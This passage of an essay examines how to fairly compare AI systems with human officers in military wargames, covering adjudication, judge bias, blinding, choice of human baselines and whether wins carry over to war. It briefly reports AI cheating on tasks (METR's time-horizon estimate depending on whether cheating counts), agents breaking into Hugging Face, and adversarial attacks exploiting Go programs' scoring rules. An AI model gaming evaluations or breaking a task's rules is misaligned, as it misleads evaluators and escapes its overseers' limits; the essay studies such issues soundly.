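Armed forces already use software to help with rulings, generally with people in charge. The U.S. Air Force first used its WarMatrix system in GE 26, a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. The game involved more than 150 people, and the players completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours. The Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) says that WarMatrix connects existing models and data, uses physics-based simulation to inform rulings, and keeps people at the centre of adjudication.

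WarMatrix is strongest on questions such as whether a missile can reach a ship, which Downes-Martin thinks are the easiest to adjudicate. It also records decisions and the evidence behind them, so outsiders could review the rulings. The Air Force calls the adjudication repeatable, but it hasn't published how often people overruled the models or whether a second team would have ruled the same way. An outside review would be useful because the game was meant to inform the service's leaders about their own future forces.

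*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, in Small Wars Journal, describes a game held at the college on 12 November 2025 in which an AI system had a larger role. Thirty-two officers in two groups played a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. They entered each unit's task and location in a spreadsheet, and a language model with access to doctrine and tables of missile effectiveness returned a ruling of 800 to 1,200 words, listing losses, new positions and remaining fuel. The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand finished one or two.

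After each ruling, the officers took 60 to 90 seconds to check it. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated the density of enemy missile attacks, and they stopped supply units from moving without orders. Earlier versions of the system had favoured Blue unacceptably. The model also detected a fuel shortage that the supply officers had missed.

Like Ugaki, the officers were therefore correcting the referee of their own game, although their corrections made the game harder for them. That reflects well on these officers, who were there to learn. Letting players correct the referee would be a poor arrangement for a trial with a contract at stake, because players who correct a ruling within 90 seconds are most likely to notice the rulings that hurt them.

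The instructors and students who wrote the account also say that hundreds of random trials within each turn made nine turns equivalent to 900. Repeated trials show how results vary under a given set of assumptions. But if the model sets the effectiveness of Red's missiles at half its true value, every trial will contain that error.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) presents a language model for wargames that issues more than 200 rulings an hour, compared with 15 to 20 for human adjudicators, and claims that it also matches them in quality. There are good reasons for caution. The paper gives the training data for the companion planning model as 2 billion tokens in one place and reports processing 2.048 trillion in another, which would mean going through the same material about a thousand times. It also reports that 47 senior strategists supplied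 the system's requirements, that 47 annotated its training examples and that 47 evaluated it. If these were the same people, they were evaluating work they had helped to produce.

Even a sound result of this kind would show only that the model's rulings resemble those of human adjudicators. If human adjudicators are as overconfident about unfamiliar wars as Downes-Martin believes, a model that copies them well will reproduce that overconfidence while making 200 rulings an hour. An earlier article, *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, concluded that games meant to discover something new would still need human adjudicators, with better tools to help them.

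### Knowledge, bias and interest

No one is ideally suited to decide what happened in the game. The people who know most about a system or a campaign often have the most to gain from a particular result.

| Judge | Knowledge | Likely bias | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving officers | Current doctrine, forces and plans | Prefer moves that resemble their training | Promotion may depend on someone whose plan or programme is on trial |
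| Retired commanders | Experience of high command | May read a new problem as an old war | No promotions to seek, but some consult for industry |
| Programme office | The system's purpose and known faults | Tends to see failures as fixable | Its budget depends on success |
| Vendor | The software in detail | Favours problems that suit its product | Sales |
| Computer model | Whatever its designers included | Repeats the same errors and omits what is hard to count | None, though whoever sets its parameters may have one |
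| AI judge | Wide reading, but little about this game beyond its instructions | May favour writing like its own | None, though its developer may also have built the contestant |
| Independent evaluators | Test design and statistics | May misread military details | Weaker, but they need funding and future access |

*The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) warns that the director's own superiors, the senior players and the sponsor can each spoil a game. In an AI trial, the vendor can too. None of them needs to cheat to do so. For example, a programme office can favour the software by choosing a scenario with good data and a short deadline, where software does well, even if an honest referee makes every later ruling.

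It makes sense to divide the work. A computer model can be used to settle questions of fuel, distance and the range of likely losses. Officers from outside the programme can judge how the enemy would react, and independent evaluators can choose the scenarios, keep the records and count the results. The vendor and the programme office should explain how the system works but have no vote.

Epstein suggests a useful figure to publish alongside such a split: the share of the score that depends on judgement. If a simple total takes 85% of its points from mechanical checks and 15% from a judge, changing the judge can move each side's total by at most 15 percentage points. That could reverse a five-point lead but not a 40-point one.

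### Blinding, independent ratings and appeal

Blinding means not telling the judges whether a move came from the software or the staff. It reduces prejudice for or against the machine and makes it harder for anyone with a stake in the product to favour it. The annotators in the Greek study of ten battles worked this way, but nobody has said publicly whether the DASH raters did.

To hide who wrote each move from the judges, the organisers should put every move into the same template, limit its length and release both sides' moves together. Otherwise, judges could tell that an AI wrote a plan because it arrived in eight seconds with perfect formatting. The organisers can check whether the blinding worked by asking judges to guess who wrote each of 20 moves. A judge who can't tell should get about ten right, and would get 17 or more by luck only about once in 800 attempts. AI judges need blinding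 too. Epstein cites research in which they favoured their own text, and the bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising it.

Blinding doesn't stop a senior judge from swaying junior ones, so judges also need to rate each move alone and reveal their ratings at the same moment, a procedure that Epstein takes from the wargame designer Tom Mouat. Suppose five officers put the chance of a successful crossing at 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 90%. The average is 48%, but the median is 40%, and it would still be 40% if the last officer had said 99%. Using the median therefore limits the influence of one judge who is eccentric or has a stake in the result. If all five learned the same mistaken doctrine, the median will be wrong too, so at least some of the judges should come from another service or an allied country.

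The organisers should then publish the spread of ratings along with the median. If a game depends on a crossing that judges rated anywhere from 30% to 90% likely to succeed, its result is weaker than if every judge had said about 40%, and readers can't tell the difference if they see only the winner. Reporting the disagreement mainly guards against false confidence. Epstein's panel suggests that organisers shouldn't rely on it with AI judges, because the judges' disagreements didn't show which outcomes the panel had changed. Running the same AI judge again is a better check.

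Appeals let each side correct a referee who has missed a fact. The staff may know that the bridge can't carry tanks, or the AI system may have found a fuel depot that the referee overlooked. Each side should be able to challenge a ruling in writing, at equal length, by pointing to a fact in the scenario or the rules. Without those limits, appeals would reward whichever side argues better, which could easily be a language model. Someone who had no part in the original ruling should decide the appeal before learning which side the decision would help. Van Riper had no such person to appeal to in 2002, and in the Midway rehearsals the man who objected to the ruling could overturn it himself.

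## Which humans the AI is compared with

If a fair referee rules that an AI system's plan for a river crossing was better than a human staff's, a defence ministry would still want to know who was on that staff. The headline "AI beats human planners" would be true whether the staff was six lieutenants who met that morning or a division's planners who had worked together for a year, but the lieutenants are much easier to beat.

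Elite opponents were easy to find in Stratego because the game has world championships and a rating list. Armies don't rate planners this way, so organisers who want an elite staff have to choose people by rank, schooling (for example at the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies), operational record, or measured performance on decisions like those in the trial. The first three are easy to look up but are weak evidence of how well someone decides.

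### Rank, schooling and record

Rank mostly reflects what promotion and selection boards thought of an officer's file. Task & Purpose's *Army axes promotion boards that weighed opinions of peers, subordinates for commanders* describes how the US Army picks battalion and brigade commanders. A board reviews more than 1,000 files, some in minutes. One former officer calculated that the most important comments average 18 words per evaluation, and that boards generally look at five evaluations.

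In 2019, the Army began testing a fuller assessment, which included ratings by peers and subordinates and scores for writing, speaking, fitness and strategic potential. One officer whom the board had ranked last of 30 candidates came first in the new assessment. The programme's supporters publicised that case, so it is probably extreme, and it can't show which ranking was right. But if two official methods can give such different results for one person, a colonel's rank isn't much of a guide to skill. The Army cancelled the programme in 2025.

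In November 2024 the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that all four services it examined plan how to evaluate their officer-evaluation systems. Most of the 19 promotion-board members it interviewed trusted the reports they read. One thought the reports were of limited use because they give "the best possible image of the officer", according to Dayton Daily News' *Military services need more training, better feedback on officer evaluations*. *The Case for a Joint Evaluation* points out that each service writes its reports under its own rules. This makes an Army file hard to compare with a Navy file.

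Schooling is a little better, because schools grade officers' answers to planning problems. But a high grade from an instructor may mean only that the officer plans the way the instructor would.

An operational record shows how an officer performed in real operations, but it depends heavily on luck, the enemy and the troops. If 1,000 equally skilled colonels each commanded five operations, with an even chance of success in each, about 31 would succeed every time (1,000 × 0.5⁵) and would look like the best commanders in the army. Few officers today have commanded even five operations against an enemy of similar strength.

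### When experience makes an expert

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when people should trust an expert's judgement. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors, while Klein had studied people, such as fire commanders, who decide well under pressure. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably precede what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus among researchers that such expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

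A fire commander usually meets both conditions. Buildings give warning signs before they collapse, and the commander soon finds out whether the roof held.

War meets the first condition better than one might expect. Kahneman and Klein class it with poker, as an activity in which good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success. War does worse on the second condition, the chance to learn from results. A poker player sees thousands of hands and learns the result of each within minutes. A division staff might plan a few large exercises a year and may never plan a real campaign. If it does, the result comes months later and depends on many other people's decisions.

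At the strategic level, the first condition often fails too. Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting as practically impossible, and cite research by Philip Tetlock in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A general could therefore be very good at getting a division across a river but no better than a newspaper reader at predicting what the enemy's ally will do in three years. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal in most professions. Organisers therefore have to show that the humans in a trial are elite at the particular task being tested.

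Quick, clear feedback can also be wrong. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early 20th-century physician who felt patients' tongues to check his hunches about who would develop typhoid. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his predictions came true. Similarly, an exercise scripted for Blue to win, as Millennium Challenge became, could teach officers that a bad plan works.

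Organisers of a comparison who ask generals to name their best planners may get confident but wrong answers, unless the generals have seen how those officers' plans turned out. Kahneman had this problem when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and interviews. He felt sure he could tell how each would perform, but results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value.

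The research also suggests that some trials measure the wrong thing. Klein found that fire commanders usually came up with a single option, imagined how it would play out, and changed or dropped it if they saw a flaw. Later studies found the same pattern in military command. A trial that counts options per minute, as the Air Force did in DASH-2, gives such a commander no credit for going straight to a good plan. (Doctrine does ask a staff for several options, so the count isn't meaningless.)

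Experts may also be a low standard for comparison. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, that compared experts' judgements with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency, and they were still often wrong. An AI system could likewise predict an enemy government's behaviour better than senior officers and still be too unreliable to use.

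### The Joint Warfighter Evaluation

The Pentagon has begun trying to measure officers' decisions directly. On 22 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, a test for colonels and Navy captains who are up for promotion to one-star general or admiral. The 28 May memo that started the work named operational analysis, communication and decision-making as the skills to assess, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon creates ‘Joint Warfighting Evaluation’ for general and admiral promotions*.

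The figures for the services come from internal documents that Fox News reviewed and Military Times summarised. The Pentagon had not confirmed the figures when Military Times published its report. The Joint Staff figures come from a report by A News, a Turkish outlet, on documents that The Hill obtained.

| Version | Officers | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Army | about 900 | Remote written test, then a digital wargame |
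| Air Force | about 1,330 | Two-hour online analysis, then a one-hour simulation |
| Space Force | about 125 | Similar to the Air Force's |
| Navy | about 308 | Three-hour written test and a two- to three-hour wargame, both at the Naval War College |
| Marine Corps | up to 175 | Eight-hour remote test on an AI-enabled platform, with written and situational-judgement questions |
| Joint Staff | 50 to 60 students | Written analysis, then an in-person phase that uses AI |

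The first assessments should take place from February to June 2027, before promotion boards meet between July and September. Nobody has decided how much the results will count. Stuart Scheller, the adviser in charge, said that performance reports would remain the "bedrock" of promotion decisions. He also conceded that no exercise can fully recreate the pressures of combat and said he expected the tests to change after the first year.

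Supporters such as Vandergriff (2026), in *Revamping the Military Promotion and Personnel System*, favour wargame competitions in which leaders play freely against their peers, to find talent that the current system misses. Critics focus on who controls the test. In a letter of 27 July published by the Office of Rep. Cisneros (2026), 15 members of Congress asked what legal authority allowed Scheller to chair the committee behind it, and whether serving generals could reject its criteria. They also noted that Hegseth had removed or blocked 22 prospective one-star officers in the previous year. If officers suspect that the test is a way to remove people, they may try to guess which answers its designers want, and their scores would then be a poor baseline for an AI system.

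The evaluation could still produce very useful data. In some versions, an AI-controlled enemy responds to the officer's moves, so hundreds of colonels might face the same software under similar conditions. But a score of 70 in the Navy's test won't be equivalent to a 70 in the Air Force's, which is shorter and remote. To put everyone on one scale, the Pentagon would have to include at least one shared problem in all six versions, and none of the published accounts mentions one. The remote tests also need a way to confirm that the officer, not a language model, wrote the answers.

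No common score for senior officers' decisions exists yet, so any claim made before mid-2027 that an AI system outperforms "elite" officers must be based on some other standard. Even a common score wouldn't show how well a staff works together, because the tests, as described, assess individuals.

### How test conditions move the result

The same officers can look very capable or incapable depending on how the organisers run the trial. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites a distinction between performance (how someone did on the day) and competence (what they are able to do). A planner who loses an hour to an unfamiliar map program performs badly but may still be an excellent planner. The distinction also applies to software, for example when a model fails because it can't open a file.

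| Condition | Favours the AI | Favours the humans |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Individuals, or strangers who met that morning | A staff that has planned together for months |
| Time | An hour or less | A day or more, with time to check and revise |
| Stress | Constant interruptions and little sleep | A quiet room |
| Tools | Programs the officers have never used | Their own maps, networks and templates |
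| Data | Clean tables in a fixed format | Sketches, rumours and reports that contradict one another |
| Preparation | Engineers adapt the AI to the problem in advance | Officers study the problem in advance and the AI doesn't |
| Attempts | Many AI runs, of which only the best counts | Many human attempts against an AI that never adapts |

These are tendencies, and the effect of data format is probably the least certain, because current language models can handle quite messy text.

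DASH-3, whose participants worked outside their training, had most of the conditions that favour the AI. Ataraxos's match against Niemeijer was closer to the opposite, since Niemeijer had three weeks to study a program that played a fixed strategy. The Mindgame tournament will probably fall in between, because the AI adapts during play but, according to MeriTalk, the organisers plan tutorials and practice sessions before the first game. The tournament's players may therefore be better at the game than most officers who outrank them.

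A condition that favours one side can still be fair if it is realistic. If a headquarters would have an hour to plan, an hour is the right limit. Preparation by engineers is also fair if they would be there in wartime, but then they belong to the AI's team and their hours should count. If two engineers spend three days preparing the data for a plan that takes the software a minute, reporting only the minute is misleading.

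Organisers should at least describe who the human participants were and how they were tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI on chemical and biological tasks, requires testers to report the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. It also covers what resources the participants had and how their test differed from the AI's. None of these details is specific to chemistry or biology, and a military trial could report them all without revealing secrets.

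In *TasteVal*, for example, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well AI models and human experts design machine-learning experiments. They recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant field, at least two for each of eight tasks, and paid each to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. People and models had the same computing budget and time limit. The same AI assistant carried out everyone's experiments, so neither people nor models wrote any code. It did so without being told whether a person or a model had designed them. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

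Jaffe and Sherburn then took the best human attempt at each task and compared it with the average of six runs by each model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Most tasks had only two or three experts, so the best of them may not be close to the best in the field. Still, the best attempt is harder to beat than the average one, so the result is more convincing than a win over the average would have been. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run, and equal spending might have widened its lead.

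### The best tool and the average officer

DASH-3 did the reverse and compared the best of six AI tools with the average human. Suppose six tools and six officers are equally skilled, and their scores vary by luck, following a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The highest-scoring tool can be expected to score about 63 and the average officer 50, a 13-point gap despite their equal skill. The highest-scoring officer can also be expected to score about 63, so comparing best with best removes the gap, as does comparing average with average.

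Comparing the best officer with the best tool is fair only if there are as many officers as tools. With 24 officers and six tools, the best officer's expected score would be about 69, which would unfairly favour the humans. STREAM asks testers to give a reason if the human figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's.

One good argument for comparing the best tool with the average staff is that an army can copy its best software to every headquarters but can't copy its best staff. A ministry deciding what to buy may therefore need to know whether that software would beat a typical staff. In that case, the organisers should pick the best tool on one set of problems and report its score on a new set, so that a lucky first score doesn't count. A win would justify claiming that the software plans better than a typical staff, but not better than an elite one.

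### A staff that uses AI

Staffs without AI are also becoming an unrealistic comparison. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which turns intelligence and operational data into options for commanders, and in August the Pentagon put a version of ChatGPT on its own platform, according to War on the Rocks. Software that makes better decisions than an unaided staff might still do worse than a staff using the same software.

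The best-known evidence on combining people with AI predates current models. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' $g$, the gap between two averages divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI ($g = -0.23$).

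Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). Two tasks from one of the experiments, which had the same design and equally accurate AI, show this pattern.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

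Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that how well people judge when to overrule an AI depends on how good they are at the task themselves. If software is much better than officers at some part of planning, a staff that reviews its work could therefore make the plan worse.

A newer analysis of the same studies gives more reason for optimism. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. A typical participant did about 30 cases in a single session, without practice. Human–AI combinations tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone when people got feedback ($g = 0.12$) and slightly worse when they didn't ($g = -0.17$), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was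 larger when the AI also explained its advice ($g = 0.30$ with feedback and $-0.31$ without).

Berger and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and none of the studies deliberately varied feedback. But their explanation is plausible because it resembles Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Officers have to learn when to trust a planning tool, and in war they will rarely find out quickly whether its advice was good. They can find out in exercises if the organisers show them which of the tool's plans failed and why. A trial that tests officers on the same day they receive new software will probably underestimate what they could do with it after a month.

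A fuller trial would give comparable problems to a staff alone, the software alone and a staff with the software. DASH-1 compared people with and without software, and the published DASH-3 figures compare people against software working alone, so neither gives all three results.

Organisers could also test different ways of dividing the work between people and AI. In more than 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Those combinations did somewhat better than the stronger partner alone ($g = 0.22$), but there were so few results that the difference could be due to chance. In a headquarters, the split could follow the doctrinal tests, with the software checking feasibility and the officers judging acceptability.

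## Whether a win in a game predicts success in war

If an AI system beat strong, rested and well-equipped officers under a fair referee, a defence ministry would still want to know whether the system would do better than they would in a war. Many professional wargamers would say their games were never meant to answer that question.

### What wargames are for

In 1914, a Scientific American correspondent watched officers at the US Army War College study a map and reported that they were playing "to get results and experience, to profit by the very mistakes made", not to find out who would win. War Room (2025), the college's online journal, quotes this in an account of Pacific Strategy, a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that a few of the college's seminars have tried. The instructors sometimes adjusted results so that students had to deal with a particular problem, such as recovering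 a disabled ship. This is sensible teaching, but it makes a team's final position depend partly on what the instructors wanted to teach.

Games that investigate a question aren't usually meant to rank players either. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, says that the best designers treat a game as an expensive, one-time research project, and that how the game ends may matter less than what happens during it. For example, if the Blue team loses a day at a river crossing because nobody knows who controls the bridging equipment, the sponsor has learned something useful whether or not Blue wins. An essay in War on the Rocks compares complaints that wargames aren't "data-driven" to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis.

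Cohen also argues that language models and people approach victory differently. People have grudges and preferences, forget things, and care whether their side survives, while a model produces whatever best fits the goal it is given. That is a good reason not to use a model as a stand-in for a human enemy. It is a weaker objection to comparing models with human planners, because forgetting things such as how much fuel is left makes a planner worse.

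A working group of the Military Operations Research Society, a professional body for defence analysts, tried to define a valid wargame in 2017. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) lists three conditions: the sponsor's objectives must suit a game and drive its design, the players must follow the design, and the reporting must be honest and complete. The group called these conditions necessary but not sufficient, and none of them requires the result to match what would happen in a war. One member, Roger Meade, wrote that a game's assumptions need only be possible, not plausible, because examining improbable situations is one of the most valuable uses of a game.

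Another member, Peter Perla, borrowed a distinction from social science between internal validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and external validity, which means that its results hold outside the test. The claim that software that beat officers in a game would also beat them in a war is about external validity. Perla warns against saying "We proved that in the wargame" and insists that "Games do not predict—people do", meaning that players take lessons from a game and use them, well or badly, in their own forecasts.

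### Why armed forces rely on games anyway

Armed forces act as if games can teach them about war. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk describe Global 21, a game at the US Naval War College with over 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play. The college ran it to support the commander of the Pacific Fleet, and one aim was to produce information "applicable to real world situations". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* covers using games for planning and executive decisions as well as for training.

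Games have also changed real plans. John Hanley, a third member of the 2017 group, writes that a US Navy study group used them from 1981 to 1983 to develop ideas that quickly altered the Navy's war plans. The Pentagon's new test for colonels up for promotion includes wargames too. An official who dismisses a win by software because it came in a game should therefore be able to explain why a colonel's score in a wargame counts.

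Hanley goes further and says gaming has demonstrated predictive value. In February 1990, the same study group played a game about an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, and Iraq invaded Kuwait that August. According to Hanley, the game correctly predicted what would drive the Soviet response and showed that the Navy had too few precision weapons. The group's intelligence officer, by then serving in the Persian Gulf, sent home for the game books because they were better than the intelligence he could get there.

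Hanley lists these impressive successes without counting the games that pointed the wrong way, so nobody can work out a success rate from them. Most of the examples show that a game brought problems and pressures to light, not that its winner was the better commander. Hanley also says that one play of a wargame can't predict a specific outcome, any more than one baseball game predicts the score of the next.

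The reply therefore shows that games can provide real information about war. To conclude that the winner is the better planner, a ministry would have to rule out other explanations for the win, most importantly an error in the simulator, an opponent who couldn't adapt, a familiar scenario, and luck.

### Errors in the simulator

Every simulator is wrong somewhere, and adding detail can make it worse. Hanley gives a rule of thumb from operations research, in which the error in a model's result is about the error in a typical variable multiplied by the square root of the number of variables. For a model with 5,000 random variables, each about 10% off, that gives

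$$0.10 \times \sqrt{5000} \approx 7$$

An analyst could then trust the answer only to within a factor of about seven. This estimate is rough because real errors vary in size and may be correlated.

A simulator's errors do more harm the more options a player tests. For example, 1,000 plans for crossing a river might each have a true 50% chance of success, while the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a staff tests three of the plans, the highest estimate will be about 58% on average. If software tests all 1,000, the highest will be about 82%, although that plan is no better than the others and ranks first only because the simulator overrates it most.

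A Go program can beat a much stronger opponent by exploiting the scoring rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The first attacker left stones in an area that KataGo controlled, led KataGo to pass too early, and then ended the game by passing too. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but under the computer rules they stayed on the board, so KataGo got no points for the area and lost. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, yet it lost to human amateurs.

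Somebody has to decide whether wins like this count, and that decision can determine the result. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours, roughly 24 times as long, if it counted as success. METR says neither figure is robust.

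Cheating is harder to define in a wargame, because commanders are supposed to find weaknesses that the enemy has overlooked. An attack through a marsh that Red has left unguarded is clever, but it is worthless if it works only because the simulator treats the marsh as a road. Engineers could inspect surprising wins for simulator errors like this, and the organisers could publish the score with and without the disputed games. Some systems may also try to bypass the game altogether. Cohen cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as a reason to doubt that a model would follow a wargame's rules.

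### An opponent with no chance to adapt

An enemy who has studied how a system plays may do much better against it than one who meets it for the first time. Game theorists call the weakness that such an enemy can use exploitability. It applies most simply to a game between two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the system plays strategy $\sigma$ and the enemy replies with $\tau$, let $u(\tau,\sigma)$ be the enemy's expected payoff, and let $v$ be the payoff the enemy would get if both sides played perfectly. The exploitability of $\sigma$ is

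$$e(\sigma) = \max_{\tau} u(\tau,\sigma) - v$$

At the river, Blue can cross at the ford or the bridge, and Red can guard only one of them. Red scores 1 for stopping the crossing and 0 for missing it. If both sides play perfectly, each picks each crossing point half the time at random, and Red stops half the crossings, so $v = 0.5$. Now suppose Blue's software picks the ford 70% of the time. A Red commander who notices will always guard the ford and stop 70% of the crossings, so the software's exploitability is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

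The software's record might not show this weakness. Against a Red commander who guards the bridge 70% of the time out of habit, the software gets across in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of games, which looks like skill. Once Red has worked out the software's habit, it gets across in only 30%.

Researchers can't calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but they can estimate a minimum by training an attacker. A perfect opponent would gain at least as much as that attacker does. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, their first attacker lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new attacker against the corrected version. It practised on fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, and used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

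The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that Wang and colleagues judge much stronger than the best human players. When they let KataGo examine ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. If the sides alternate colours, $v$ is 50%, so a 97.3% win rate would mean an exploitability of at least 0.47.

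KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat this attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. A single Elo scale can't represent such a cycle. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions in the middle of the attack. The old attacker's win rate fell steadily, and in one test it won none of 50 games. After more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 65% of games. After the developers added more practice positions, another attacker beat a May 2024 version in 56%. The defences made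 the attack harder but did not eliminate it, even though people can easily see how to respond to these positions.

These results concern Go programs from 2022 to 2024, and newer systems may be harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues suggested that training methods that had worked in poker and Stratego might produce less exploitable programs, but they didn't test this. A world champion has searched for weaknesses in Ataraxos, the Stratego program, but only over 20 games.

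An enemy would have trouble repeating the Go attack without a copy of the software to practise on. It might steal or capture one, or practise on a similar public system, since people have used the ring trick against several Go programs. Officers also have habits that an enemy can exploit. An enemy would surely find some if it could play a million games against an officer, but it can't make a copy of an officer to practise on.

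### A scenario the system already knows

A planner who has seen a problem before may remember an answer instead of working one out. For this reason, Greek researchers removed the names and dates from ten battles before giving them to officers and language models. Hiding names is less effective when the setting is well known. Analysts have gamed and written about a war over Taiwan many times, so a language model was probably trained on a lot of text about which plans fail. A game set there is therefore a poor test of how a model would handle a war that nobody has written about, even though Taiwan may be what a defence ministry cares about most.

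A game-playing agent that trains and competes in the same simulator has practised under exactly the conditions of the test. That is fair if the aim is to find the best player of that game, but in a war, the distances, weapons and enemy behaviour will all differ somewhat from those it practised with.

A trial made up mostly of familiar scenarios can hide a system's weakness in new ones. If a system wins 80% of familiar scenarios and 50% of new ones, its overall win rate will be 77% in a trial with nine familiar scenarios for every new one. The next war is likely to be more like the new scenarios, so the organisers should report results for the two kinds separately, even if that leaves few games in each group.

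Familiarity can affect the judge as well. In Pacific Strategy, the instructors loaded their course material into a language model and let it choose the criteria for comparing the two sides' plans. It chose how well a plan balanced risk and decisiveness, combined land, sea, air and other forces, and used allies. War Room notes that these criteria generally mirror the curriculum. Software trained on the same curriculum could therefore win by matching the course material, whether or not its plan would work in the Taiwan Strait.

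The human players have the same advantage. Before the game, the students spent a day designing strategies against China, wrote a paper on a related crisis, and planned an invasion of Taiwan from the Chinese side. Good results after that preparation wouldn't show that they could plan a campaign in the Arctic.

Organisers can detect memorised answers by changing a detail that should change the plan, such as halving the fuel or moving the only bridge twenty kilometres upstream. A planner who still sends the tanks to the bridge's old site is working from memory. Changing a detail tests whether the planner understands the problem, whereas removing the names tests only whether the planner recognised it.

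### Luck read as skill

People tend to think better of a decision when it turns out well, even if they know that luck determined the result. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five studies in which undergraduates read about other people's decisions, including the odds at the time and what happened afterwards. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, though 8% of patients died from it. The operation succeeded in one version, and the man died in another.

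In Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants rated a physician's thinking as better when the patient survived, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Baron and Hershey found the same bias in ratings of the decision-maker's competence, in people's willingness to let that person decide for them, and in decisions about gambling for money. The participants who were asked said that results shouldn't affect their ratings, but they still gave higher ratings when the results were good.

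Learning from a result is sometimes reasonable, because a good outcome can be a sign that the decision-maker knew something the judge didn't. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by making sure their participants understood that they had all the relevant information. Wargame judges rarely know everything a player considered, so they should give the result some weight.

That weight should usually be small. Suppose half of all plans are good and win 60% of the time, while the other half are poor and win 40% of the time. After a single win, the chance that a plan is good rises from 50% to only 60%. If the same plan wins three times in a row, the chance is

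$$\frac{0.6^3}{0.6^3 + 0.4^3} \approx 0.77$$

Someone who calls a plan brilliant after one victory is almost certainly reading too much into it.

Wargame players can easily make this mistake because they see only one of the ways the game could have gone. Perla points out that the less real experience players have of a situation, the more a game will shape their beliefs about it. Few officers alive have fought a large naval battle, so a sinking in a game may influence their thinking for the rest of their careers, even if it depended on one roll of the dice.

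Judges can rate each plan before they learn the result, so that it doesn't sway them. The organisers can also replay the same orders with new dice rolls, which takes little effort if a computer adjudicates. These precautions don't seem to be routine. League and Dawson looked at self-described analytic wargames, meaning games designed like experiments. Most did not do enough to measure statistical significance, account for bias or include control groups.

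### Evidence that a win might carry over

Some evidence could make it more likely that a win in a game would carry over to war, but none can prove it. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames can expose the failures of language models but aren't a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Wargames are similarly limited as tests of skill. A system that runs out of fuel in every scenario isn't ready, but one that never runs out may just have had easy scenarios.

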